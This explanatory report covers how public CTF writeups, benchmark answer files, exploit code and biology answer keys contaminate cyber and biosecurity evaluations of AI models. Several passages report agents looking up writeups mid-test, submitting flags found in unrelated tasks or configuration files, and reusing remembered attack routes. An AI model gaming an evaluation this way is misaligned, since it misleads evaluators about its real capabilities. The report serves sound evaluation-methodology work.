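# Public writeups and solution leakage in cyber and biosecurity tests of AI models

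## What these tests measure and how a public answer can reach a model

AI developers, government institutes and private firms test new AI models for skills that could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Many also work as agents that can run commands, read the output and choose the next step. Testers take many tasks from old competitions, textbooks and research papers, and the solutions are often on the public web. A model can therefore give the right answer because its training text contained it or because it looked the answer up, and a tester who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model solved the task itself.

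### Hacking tests

The usual test of hacking skill is the capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge. A competition organiser builds a deliberately vulnerable program, website or file and hides a secret string, the flag, in it. A player solves the challenge by extracting the flag and submitting it, with no other proof required. *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) traces these competitions to the DEF CON hacker conference of 1993 and sorts the challenges into six categories: cryptography, forensics (recovering data from damaged files or network recordings), attacks on running programs, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), web security and miscellaneous.

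An evaluator gives the model a command line on an isolated computer, the challenge's description and files, and often the address of a practice server. The model types commands until it submits a correct flag or uses up its budget. A program compares each submitted flag with the correct one, and the evaluator reports the pass rate, which is the share of tasks for which the model submitted a correct answer. The trace is the full record of an attempt, including every message, command and result. The program does not check the trace, so a flag copied from a website counts the same as one found by solving the challenge.

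Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its own challenges from "technical non-expert" and apprentice level up to practitioner and expert. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, even the expert challenges test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The ranges have no active defenders, so success there does not show whether a model could attack a well-defended company.

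### Biology tests

Biology tests rely heavily on questions. Some are multiple choice, and others call for a short written answer, which an expert or a second model grades against a list of points. A harmless question might ask what a student should change when PCR, the standard method of copying a chosen stretch of DNA, gives several products instead of one. A good answer is to raise the temperature at which the primers, short pieces of DNA that mark the ends of the stretch, attach to their target, because at a higher temperature they stay attached only where they match well. Questions in a weapons-related test have the same form but deal with dangerous material, as in the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical virology.

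Evaluators are especially interested in tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists pass on in person and seldom write down. They reason that a novice can find published instructions without an AI model but may fail without this know-how. The OpenAI paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) covers both long written-answer questions and the identification of tacit knowledge. A question about tacit knowledge loses much of its purpose once somebody publishes the answer, because the know-how is then written down.

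A written answer is also further from the dangerous act than a flag is. A model that submits a flag has at least obtained the secret, but it can name the right PCR temperature without running a reaction. AISI considers knowledge alone far from sufficient for good laboratory support, and it also tests whether models can write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) and find the fault in a failed experiment. Anthropic used an even wider mix of tests for its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, including probing by experts, computational biology tasks, and trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire a weapon.

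### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

Developers run many of these tests themselves, under safety policies that tie precautions to levels of ability. The top cyber level in OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, is Critical. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the company's model GPT-6 Astra at that level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that at this level the framework requires safeguards even when only the company's own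 staff use the model. OpenAI based the rating on public and private benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and expert-directed attacks, so no single leaked benchmark decided it.

A developer may also have to act on an inconclusive result. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company could not rule out that the model gave the degree of help with biological weapons that its policy assigns to level ASL-3, and it released the model under the safeguards for that level. More recently, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and blocks certain biology and cyber tasks. Claude Mythos 5.1 is more permissive, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly.

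Outside evaluators check the developers' work, mostly under voluntary agreements. AISI receives models before release this way, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its remit as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack, biological threats and chemical weapons. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards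 or none, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do the task. Private bodies also take part, including SecureBio, a non-profit that writes biology tests, and Irregular, a security company that builds hacking tests for developers.

### How an answer travels

Suppose the organisers of a student competition write an easy cryptography challenge called Grandmother's Cookbook. Players download an encrypted recipe and the short program that encrypted it. The program takes a secret five-letter word as its key, repeats it along the whole text, and combines each character with the matching letter of the key. It combines them using exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying XOR to an encrypted character and the original character gives back the letter of the key.

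The players know how the original text starts because the flag is at the top of the recipe, and every flag in this competition begins with "flag{". The first number in the encrypted file is 18. Computers store the letter f as 102, and 18 XOR 102 is 116, the code for t, the first letter of the key. Repeating this for the next four characters gives the whole key, "thyme", which lets the players read the recipe and its first line, flag{too_much_nutmeg}.

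A week later, one of the players publishes a writeup, which explains how to solve the challenge. It names the challenge, describes the trick, includes a ten-line script and ends with the flag. Players write such posts to teach others and build a reputation, and organisers often publish their own. *Cybench*, by Zhang, Perry and colleagues, reports that the organisers behind its 40 challenges did so.

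Researchers then collect old challenges into a benchmark. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges from a yearly competition at New York University and checked by hand that 200 of them still worked. Each challenge in their collection has a small data file that includes the flag. The test software gives the model the name, description, list of files and server address from that file, but withholds the flag. The collection is open source, so anyone can download the file and read it. If Grandmother's Cookbook went into a benchmark of this kind, its flag would be public in at least two places.

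From there it can reach a model by two routes. One is training contamination, which means that test items or their solutions are in the model's training data. Developers gather much of this data by copying public web pages in bulk, including blogs and code collections. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each next piece of text. If an evaluator later gives the model Grandmother's Cookbook, the prompt contains much the same words that preceded the solution in the writeup, and the model may continue with the trick or even the flag. This is called recall, and it means that the model produces the answer or its decisive step from memory of its training data instead of working it out. Recall is not certain, since a model cannot reproduce every page it was trained on, but it is more likely for text that occurs in many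 copies than for text that occurs once.

The other route is retrieval during the test. A model with web access searches for "Grandmother's Cookbook", opens the writeup and copies what it needs. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) also distinguishes between solutions memorised in training and solutions fetched during the evaluation. Retrieval is a form of what Hamin and Edelman (CAISI, 2025) call solution contamination, where a model accesses information that improperly reveals a solution.

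Blocking the internet stops retrieval because the model can no longer open the writeup. It doesn't prevent training contamination, because whatever the model retained from the writeup is already in its weights. Using a challenge from a competition held after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, prevents training contamination but not retrieval. An evaluator therefore has to deal with each route separately. Even an offline test can leak the answer if somebody leaves it in the test's own files, as CAISI found when models came upon a flag in a configuration file.

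The routes also differ in the evidence they leave. A model must issue a command to retrieve a writeup, and a reader can find that command in the trace. Some evaluators can therefore report a clean solve rate, the share of tasks that a model passed with no sign in the trace of a looked-up or exposed answer. Recall needs no command, so a model that remembers the script for Grandmother's Cookbook can look the same in the trace as one that knows enough cryptography to see the trick at once. Test authors can place a canary string, a unique marker, in their files so that its later appearance in training data reveals the contamination, but this does not help with a blogger's writeup that leaves the marker out.

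### What counts as a leak

Public texts differ in how much of a challenge they give away. At one extreme, a text contains the answer itself, such as the string flag{too_much_nutmeg} or, in biology, the letter of the correct option in a published answer key. Submitting a leaked answer demonstrates no skill in cryptography or laboratory work. This kind of leakage is also the easiest to defeat, since the organisers can encrypt the recipe again with a new flag and the old string will fail.

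A worked solution still works after that change. The script from the writeup recovers any flag from the file, as long as the key has five letters and the flag begins with the same five characters. A model that finds or remembers the script still needs some competence to run it and may have to correct a file name, but somebody else has already done the hard part, which was noticing that the opening of the text reveals the key. For flaws in real software, the equivalent is published exploit code, a program that uses a particular vulnerability. In biology, it is a paper or forum post that describes the same fault as the question and how to fix it. Lee and colleagues count using a writeup as cheating, along with copying a flag, because a writeup usually explains the key steps. A test item is leaked if its answer or a worked solution is public. A withheld item has never been published, and evaluators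 show it only under controlled conditions.

The general technique is also public, but calling it a leak isn't useful. Any introduction to cryptography explains that a short repeating key is weak against an attacker who knows part of the message. A model that learned this from a textbook and applies it to a cookbook file it has no record of is doing what a good student would do. To exclude such knowledge, an evaluator would have to test a model that had learned nothing about the subject. Human players also learn largely from old writeups, and Lee and colleagues note that in live competitions they normally begin by searching the web for relevant techniques and related cases. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* likewise treats it as legitimate for a model to consult software documentation, "cheat sheets" or a public database of factorised numbers during a cyber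 test.

Both recall and skill thus draw on public knowledge, so evaluators need another way to tell them apart. The most workable one is to check whether the model can apply what it knows to a problem whose solution nobody has published. Suppose the organisers lengthen the key to eight letters. The five known characters now reveal only five letters of it. A model that has only the remembered script is stuck, because the script repeats those five letters without a gap, falls out of step with the real key after the opening, and prints mostly gibberish. Someone who understands the method tries other key lengths and finds that at a length of eight, five characters out of every eight become readable. They guess that one of the half-readable words is "butter" and use it to work out the rest of the key.

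In practice, a model may partly remember a solution and work out the rest. The purpose of the test also matters. In NIST's *Background* to its work on cheating, whether a solution counts as unintended depends on what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood of the rules. For a test on known software flaws, CAISI now lets models download and inspect the target's source code but forbids them to look up exploit code or a detailed analysis of the flaw. It is harder to decide which public sources to allow in biology, where some tests are meant to measure knowledge. A model that learned the PCR remedy from a textbook does know it and can pass it on to a user, but it is uncertain whether the model could help a user whose experiment fails in a way that no textbook describes.

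### Two ways to misread a score

An evaluator who mistakes recall or retrieval for skill overstates the danger. If a model passes a set of old challenges because the writeups were in its training data, the developer may conclude that the model can break into unfamiliar systems, and may withhold or restrict a model that cannot. Restrictions can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that Claude Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, because the company routed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Leaked answers also distort comparisons between models, because a model that looks up flags will outscore an equally able one that follows the intent of the instructions.

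The opposite error is to dismiss a real ability as memorisation. A model that could have learned the answer from a published writeup may still have solved the task without it. For example, a model may well have broken the cipher in Grandmother's Cookbook by itself, even though the solution had been on a blog for years. An evaluator who discounts every such pass will underrate a capable model. CAISI warns that overly restrictive rules during the test can have the same effect by ruling out methods that would be available in a realistic setting. Some real attackers also don't need to discover anything new. A model can do damage by finding published exploit code and running it against a company that has not updated its software. A developer that attributes such a model's score to memorisation may release the model without the safeguards the score should have triggered.

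## Competition writeups and exploit code in training data

Competition players publish writeups, and security researchers publish details of flaws in real software. Both can end up in training data. A model trained on them may memorise the solutions, but it may also learn methods that it can use on other problems.

### Writeups and where they collect

Most writeups include the final script, the flag, a description of what stood out in the challenge's files or on its server, and the player's commands and dead ends. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used thousands of these writeups to train models to hack.

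The researchers took their writeups from CTFtime, a website that lists competitions and collects competitors' solutions. Many entries held little more than a link to another site or to an abandoned code repository. The researchers deleted all links, dropped texts shorter than 1,000 characters, and kept only writeups from which a language model could extract a verifiable flag. They also excluded the competitions that supplied their test challenges. That left 6,188 writeups on 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions, dated between 2017 and 2025. The average is only 1.3 writeups per challenge, so few of these challenges have enough copies to make memorisation likely, unless blogs hold more.

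Many other challenges may have no writeup on CTFtime. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 8,361 writeups with 658 archived challenges and found matches for only 150 of the challenges (23%). Their approximate text matching probably missed some, and other solutions may exist on personal blogs that CTFtime doesn't list. Even so, evaluators can't assume that every old challenge has a public solution.

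The challenges themselves are kept in public archives, several of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The 658 in CTF-Dojo came from an archive that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. Benchmarks add more copies. InterCode-CTF, a collection of 100 tasks from the high-school practice site picoCTF, keeps its tasks and their correct answers in a data file on GitHub. The Amazon researchers behind Cyber-Zero repaired faulty tasks in three benchmarks and published the repaired versions in their own repository, Amazon Science's *Cyber-Zero*. Its file list includes solution folders for some of the Cybench challenges. A developer that excludes the original benchmark from its training data may still pick up a copy like this one.

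Some practice sites try to delay the publication of solutions. According to *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Hack The Box, where users break into deliberately vulnerable machines, discourages walkthroughs for active machines. The site keeps retired machines in a separate section. Evaluators who use retired machines are therefore choosing the ones most likely to have published solutions.

### Fixed flags and flags made for each run

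A challenge with a fixed flag has the same answer for every player for as long as it exists. In the CTF-Dojo archive, a checking program stores a hash of the flag, a fingerprint that can be used to check submissions but can't practically be turned back into the flag. The hash hides the flag from players who open the checker, but once somebody publishes the flag in a writeup, a model that has seen it next to the challenge's name can recite it.

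Other challenges generate a new flag each time the test environment starts and store it where only a successful attacker should be able to read it. The flag did not exist when the developer trained the model, so the training data cannot contain it. If the model submits the flag, it must have read it there or found it exposed elsewhere in the environment.

As the example of Grandmother's Cookbook showed, a model can reuse a remembered script even if the flag is new. It may not need the script, though. If the model can write the code itself, it could be enough to remember one sentence, "the key repeats and the recipe starts with the flag", which is probably easier to retain than an arbitrary string.

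New flags are also easier to create for some challenges than for others. A server can generate one at start-up. In a cryptography or reverse-engineering puzzle, the flag is often inside a file that the player downloads, so the evaluator has to rebuild that file from its source. Rebuilding is quick for an encrypted text but takes much longer for a ten-year-old program that no longer compiles.

For CTF-Dojo, the researchers also varied incidental details: they changed port numbers (the numbered channels through which a program accepts connections) and file locations, and added irrelevant code. Over four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges with these variations and 169 without them, while DeepSeek-V3 solved 217 with them and 156 without. A model that depended on memorised details should have done worse with the variations. However, software had set up the environments automatically,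 and some contained errors, so each change of settings also gave the models another chance at a working version. That could explain the whole improvement, so the result is weak evidence about recall.

### How old the public challenges are

The three usual public collections are all old by now. InterCode-CTF came out in August 2023, NYU CTF Bench contains challenges from 2017 to 2023, and Cybench has challenges from four professional competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The 2024 Cybench challenges would still have been new to one tested version of GPT-4, which had a knowledge cutoff of 6 November 2023. But all 340 challenges are older than the newest training data of any model trained on data from 2025, which very likely includes the leading models of late 2026. Evaluators of such a model can't compare its results on older challenges with its results on newer ones from the same collections.

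Researchers still use the collections. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a September report on models trained for cyber work, uses Cybench and NYU CTF Bench to measure hacking skill. A newsletter by Doroshenko lists a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on InterCode-CTF. The model may well have solved the tasks itself, since they are at high-school level, but it could also have got that score from the public answer file. Anthropic avoids this problem when it enters Claude in live competitions, where the challenges are new.

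The dates show only that a model could have read the solutions. Evidence that it remembers them has to come from what it does.

### Signs that models remember

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, ran an early check for leaked solutions. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) described an agent that solved 81 of 85 usable InterCode-CTF tasks, or 95%. Earlier teams had reported 29%, 40% and 72% on slightly different selections of tasks. The size of the jump made the researchers suspicious. They had also noticed that when a version of the agent based on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo got stuck, it sometimes offered flags from unrelated tasks.

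They therefore told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, with up to 12 turns per task. It got nine right, about one in ten if the probe covered the same 85 tasks.

The figure probably overstates how many flags the agent remembered. The agent needed only one or two turns for seven of the nine, which the researchers took as a sign that these tasks were simple. The flag in a beginner's task may be only one decoding step away from the text of the question, and a model can do that step without running a command. Two of the seven are also the same task, which appears twice in the collection. However, the probe could not detect when an agent remembered how to solve a task but not its flag, because the agent would have had nothing to submit.

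During an ordinary run on Task 16, the agent went to a website address that belonged to Task 54, found the correct flag for Task 54 there and submitted it. A model is unlikely to guess such an address, so it had probably seen the task or a text about it in training. Turtayev and colleagues concluded that the GPT models' training data probably included part of the collection, though they could not confirm that it included all of it.

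They still believed that most of their improvement was real, and their figures support this. GPT-4o solved 43 of the 85 tasks with the simple original agent and ten attempts per task. It solved 79 with the improved agent and five attempts, even when it did all the planning. The model's weights were the same both times, so it had the same memorized material to draw on. Better prompts may have helped it recall more of that material, but other changes, such as extra software and longer excerpts of each command's output, mainly help the model carry out the tasks.

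In *How not to test LLM models*, theartificialq (2026), a single tester, describes a more recent case from a comparison of models on retired Hack The Box machines. At the start of one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a routine scan to see which services the machine offered. It recognised the machine from its training and planned to use the known route of attack instead of looking for one itself. The tester threw out the results and switched to recently published machines, but then found another model searching the web for writeups.

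This anecdote includes screenshots but no count of how often such things happened. It adds to the Palisade probe because the model recalled a route of attack, not just a flag. The model also wrote that it recognized the machine. Evaluators can search traces for such remarks, but finding none is little evidence that a model didn't rely on memory.

A model can remember the right answer and still fail to use it. *Watching Agents Work*, a review of agents' traces by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes a run in which the model named the right vulnerability and technique three times in forty turns but did something else each time. In another run, the model worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because of one wrongly encoded character. Passing a multi-step test therefore usually requires some skill in carrying out the attack, even if the idea came from memory.

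### Training on writeups on purpose

Cyber-Zero tests whether a model trained on writeups learns more than the answers to the challenges they describe. Zhuo and colleagues excluded from the training data every writeup from the competitions that supplied their test challenges, so a model that had learned only answers would not improve on the test.

A writeup leaves out many of the commands and most of the output that a complete trace would include, and the original servers are often gone. The researchers therefore had one language model play the contestant and another play the computer. The contestant received the challenge but not the writeup or the flag, which only the model playing the computer had. That model generated plausible output for each command and could give a short hint when the contestant was going wrong. The researchers kept the attempts that ended with the correct flag and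 weren't too long, which left 9,464 traces, and fine-tuned several existing models on them.

The largest of their main models, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, improved from 65.9% to 82.4% on InterCode-CTF, from 4.7% to 13.5% on NYU CTF Bench and from 5.0% to 17.5% on Cybench. That works out to 71 of the 323 usable challenges solved before the training and 108 after, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. Amazon Science's repository page gives the gain as up to 13.1 points, but the paper's results support the lower figure.

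Part of such a gain is unrelated to hacking. A smaller model built for software engineering went from 0% to 46.2% on InterCode-CTF after the same training. The researchers read its earlier attempts and found that it had failed to follow basic instructions, so it had presumably learned how to operate the test software as well as how to hack. Variety in the training material mattered too. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 60.4% on InterCode-CTF before this training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the challenges, and 73.6% after training on all of them. If the traces taught only the format of the test, even a tenth of them should have helped somewhat.

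CTF-Dojo replaced the simulation with 658 challenges that actually run. The researchers removed three challenges by hand because they also appeared in the test benchmarks. Two models solved 274 of the remaining challenges, and the researchers trained Qwen3 on 486 of the successful traces. The largest version's score across the three benchmarks rose from 22.0% to 31.9%, nearly the same gain as Cyber-Zero's with about one-twentieth as many traces.

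CTF-Dojo also measured how much a writeup helps a model that can read it while attempting the challenge. The researchers took the writeups that matched a challenge, removed the flags, and checked by hand that none remained. They then gave six models the same challenges with and without the writeups. With them, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solve rate rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, and that of the smallest model, Qwen3-14B, rose from 12.9% to 21.1%. Only 150 challenges had a matching writeup, so if results on the others did not change, the 49 additional solves amount to about a third of those 150.

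That third is a useful reference point for recall. A model seldom remembers a writeup as completely as it can read one in its prompt, so models like these should usually benefit less from remembering the method. Newer models may benefit more from the same writeup because they make fewer mistakes in following it, but they also solve more challenges without help, which leaves fewer where a writeup could make a difference.

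Zhuo and colleagues then deleted the writeup text from the traces to keep the hints out of the training data. Two authors read a random fifth of the traces to check that the model's reasoning did not repeat or paraphrase the hints. The strategy in a hinted attempt still came partly from the writeup, so the trained models learned indirectly from published solutions.

Neither set of removals fully prevents leakage. Cyber-Zero excluded whole competitions, which removes direct solutions, but competition organisers reuse old tricks and sometimes whole puzzles. The before-and-after scores also can't rule out that Qwen3 was exposed to solutions to the test challenges during its original training, and that the extra practice made it better at using what it had memorised.

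Transferable skill is still the simplest explanation for most of the improvement, because the gains appeared on three collections of different difficulty and generally grew with the variety of the training challenges. Other developers have taken the same approach. In *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) list a model that was trained on 300 Hack The Box writeups and matched a general model ten times its size. They also find that hacking competitions are now used to train models as well as test them.

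An evaluator can't discount a score merely because the model has read many writeups. Deleting all writeups from the training data would make old challenges a cleaner test, but it would probably also make the model worse at hacking.

### What advisories, patches and exploits give away

Tests based on real software draw on another body of public text. People who discover a vulnerability usually tell the maintainers privately and let them fix it. A short description then often appears in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, which gives each vulnerability a number. The US government's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity rating and links to further material, which may include exploit code.

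These documents reveal different amounts about a flaw. An advisory names the affected software and the type of flaw, and perhaps the component that contains it. A patch, the change that repairs the flaw, shows exactly where it is. If the new version checks the length of an input and the old one did not, a reader can infer that an overlong input triggered the flaw. Published exploit code reveals the most, because a user may only have to adapt it to the target.

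*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects and varies how much information they get about each one. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. At level 0 it gets only the vulnerable source code. Level 1, the standard test, adds a short description of the flaw. Level 2 adds the record of a crash, which shows where in the code it happened, and level 3 adds the patch and the repaired code.

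With GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded on 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and about 9.4% at level 1, which adds a description that is typically only 24 words long. It did much better again at level 3, which also provides the crash record and the patch. The typical patch changes seven lines in one file of a program with almost 400,000 lines. A model that remembers the advisory for a level 0 task is in effect working at level 1, and one that remembers the patch is closer to level 3.

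### GPT-4 and the one-day vulnerabilities

A 2024 experiment led to a public dispute over whether a model had written its own exploits or found them. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software. A one-day vulnerability is public, but the owner of the target system has not yet patched it. The researchers gave GPT-4 a terminal, a web browser, web search and the CVE description, and allowed it five attempts at each vulnerability.

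GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 vulnerabilities (87%) in at least one attempt, although only 40% of individual attempts succeeded. Nine other models exploited none. Without the CVE descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one (7%). The researchers concluded that it was much better at exploiting known vulnerabilities than at finding them.

"LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities" also addresses training contamination in its test of a GPT-4 agent on 15 vulnerabilities. Eleven became public after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of those, or 82%. Memorized training data can't explain those nine successes. The agent also exploited all four older vulnerabilities, but four are too few for a useful comparison.

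The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that the agent didn't need to remember anything, since it could search the web. *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) reports public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, all of them simple and each linked from the official database entry. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 had acted as an intelligent scanner, finding and applying existing code, which is useful automation but not evidence that it can write exploits.

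Rohlf tested this explanation by giving GPT-4 only the CVE description of a vulnerability, with no web access. The model failed because the description lacked a technical detail that the public exploits contain. The test covered only one vulnerability, and Rohlf doesn't report giving GPT-4 the tools or repeated attempts that Fang and colleagues allowed.

The agent's traces could have settled the dispute by showing whether it opened the exploits, but Fang and colleagues published neither the traces nor the code, and withheld their prompt for ethical reasons. Rohlf showed that the agent could have copied the exploits, but not that it did. The 87% therefore measures what GPT-4 could do with access to the public web. It is an unreliable measure of GPT-4's ability to develop an exploit from a description. Looking only at vulnerabilities from after the training cutoff doesn't fix this, because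 exploits for them can still be online.

The drop to 7% also has two possible explanations. Without the description, the agent doesn't know what flaw to look for, as Fang and colleagues emphasised, but it also can't easily look up the exploit online, because it doesn't know which vulnerability to search for.

Some of the same researchers later tested agents that had to find the flaws themselves. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) used 14 real vulnerabilities from after GPT-4's cutoff and had a planning agent direct several specialised ones. This team of agents did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agent designs, which shows that better organisation can get more ability out of a model. The vulnerabilities' recent dates again rule out only training contamination.

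### Before and after the cutoff

Wang and colleagues made a larger version of the date comparison with CyberGym. They split its vulnerabilities into those disclosed before and those disclosed after each model's knowledge cutoff, and compared success rates at level 1. If the models were remembering published solutions, they should have done better on the older vulnerabilities.

| Model | Disclosed before cutoff | Disclosed after cutoff | p-value (Fisher's exact test) |
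|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if the vulnerability's age had no effect. None of the four p-values is below the usual 0.05 threshold, and three of the models did slightly better on the newer vulnerabilities. Wang and colleagues concluded that contamination had little effect. They added that reproducing these flaws takes a chain of reasoning that is not publicly available for a model to memorise. CTF challenges differ in this respect because their writeups explain the reasoning.

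The newer groups are small, though, with four to eleven successes each. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 7.7 points worse on the older vulnerabilities to 6.5 points better. The model's score is about 12%, so an advantage of 6.5 points would be more than half of that. For GPT-4.1, the interval runs from about zero to 8 points in favour of the older vulnerabilities. The comparison makes it unlikely that recall produced most of these scores across all four models, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, which could hide or create an advantage.

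All four models date from 2025, and the comparison will be hard to repeat on their successors. The newest vulnerability in CyberGym became public on 21 April 2025, so a model whose training data extend beyond that date has no "after" group unless someone adds newer vulnerabilities. More recent models are also far more capable, which could change the result in either direction, because they may memorize more of their training data but also depend less on what they memorized.

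### Flaws with no published exploit

The clearest evidence that models can do more than repeat published exploits comes from previously unknown flaws. Wang and colleagues also ran agents on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects and asked them to find any flaw that would crash the program. They confirmed 22 new vulnerabilities found with GPT-5 and 7 found with GPT-4.1, including four found with both. No advisory or patch existed for the models to remember. An input that crashes a program is still far from an exploit that takes control of a system.

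In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan tested two agents on a vulnerability with no public exploit in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. The agents developed ways to read and change the running program's memory by studying the source code, debugging, and using trial and error. Heelan published the agents' raw output along with the code, so other researchers can check how the agents did it, which they can't do for the 2024 GPT-4 experiment.

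Larger exploit-writing benchmarks reuse known vulnerabilities. In ExploitGym, which grew out of CyberGym according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), agents must turn known flaws into working attacks. According to He and colleagues, its 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. The *ExploitGym* paper reports working exploits for 157 tasks with Claude Mythos Preview and 120 with GPT-5.5. These totals don't separate vulnerabilities with a public exploit from those without one, so recall could have contributed to some successes.

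On ExploitBench, a related benchmark, a model has outdone the published work at least once. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, Mythos built a browser exploit that worked more reliably than the best earlier human attempts. It may have learned from those attempts, but it can't have copied the improvement from them.

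## Textbook protocols, answer keys and public question sets in biology

Much of what biology tests cover is already in print, so an evaluator has to consider how much of each question a model could have read beforehand. For some tests, the questions and answer key are both online. For others, the question writer planted an error in a published protocol, so the question is new but the correct version is public. Some private questions have answers that appear in a textbook or research paper. Some questions call for tacit knowledge that, as far as the question writer knows, nobody has written down.

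### Questions published with their answers

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public set of four-option questions on biology, hacking and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reported 4,157 questions, which cost more than $200,000 to write. The version Amazon used in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) has 1,273 biology questions. The writers chose facts that border on or lead up to knowledge of how to make a weapon, but none of the questions covers how to make one. Experts also removed any question they considered sensitive.

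Li and colleagues published the questions and the key so that other researchers could test unlearning, or training a model to forget particular knowledge. Publication suits that purpose, but it weakens WMDP as a test of new models. A developer that copies web pages in bulk may copy the key, as could happen with the answer file of InterCode-CTF. Evaluators would also find a leaked key harder to notice than a leaked flag, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer correctly one time in four, while a flag is usually so long and arbitrary that a model that submits one without doing any work has almost certainly seen it.

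The first WMDP results show that a model can score well without having seen the answer key. Li and colleagues tested two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, before releasing the questions, so neither model could have trained on them. The models still answered 65.5% and 76.3% of the biology questions correctly. They must have learned most of this from ordinary text, such as the research papers that the question writers had used. The researchers then trained both models to respond to such papers as a novice would, without showing them any WMDP questions. The scores fell to 29.3% and 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The models also lost much of their knowledge of introductory virology, so the training had removed knowledge across the subject area, not just the tested facts.

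A high WMDP score today is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised the key. Comparing scores on public and unpublished questions may be a better check. Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and both models did about as well on these as on the public ones. At the time, this showed only that the public questions were a reasonable stand-in for more hazardous ones. If the 122 questions have stayed private, repeating the comparison on a current model would test for leakage, because a model that had memorised the key would do better on the public questions.

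Models can also answer some WMDP biology questions from the answer options alone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gave three models the options without the question and dropped the 405 questions that all three got right, almost a third of the set, leaving 868. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. The paper treats this as a shortcut, in which the wording of the options gives away the correct one. But a model that had memorised the question set might also recognise the options, so the result doesn't rule out recall. In either case, a correct answer to one of these questions is weak evidence that a model knows biology.

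Developers still use WMDP. xAI's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists it among the company's tests. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores between 58.6% and 78.2% for open models on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. On the biology questions, the leading models now score so close to the top that the questions hardly separate them, according to *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*.

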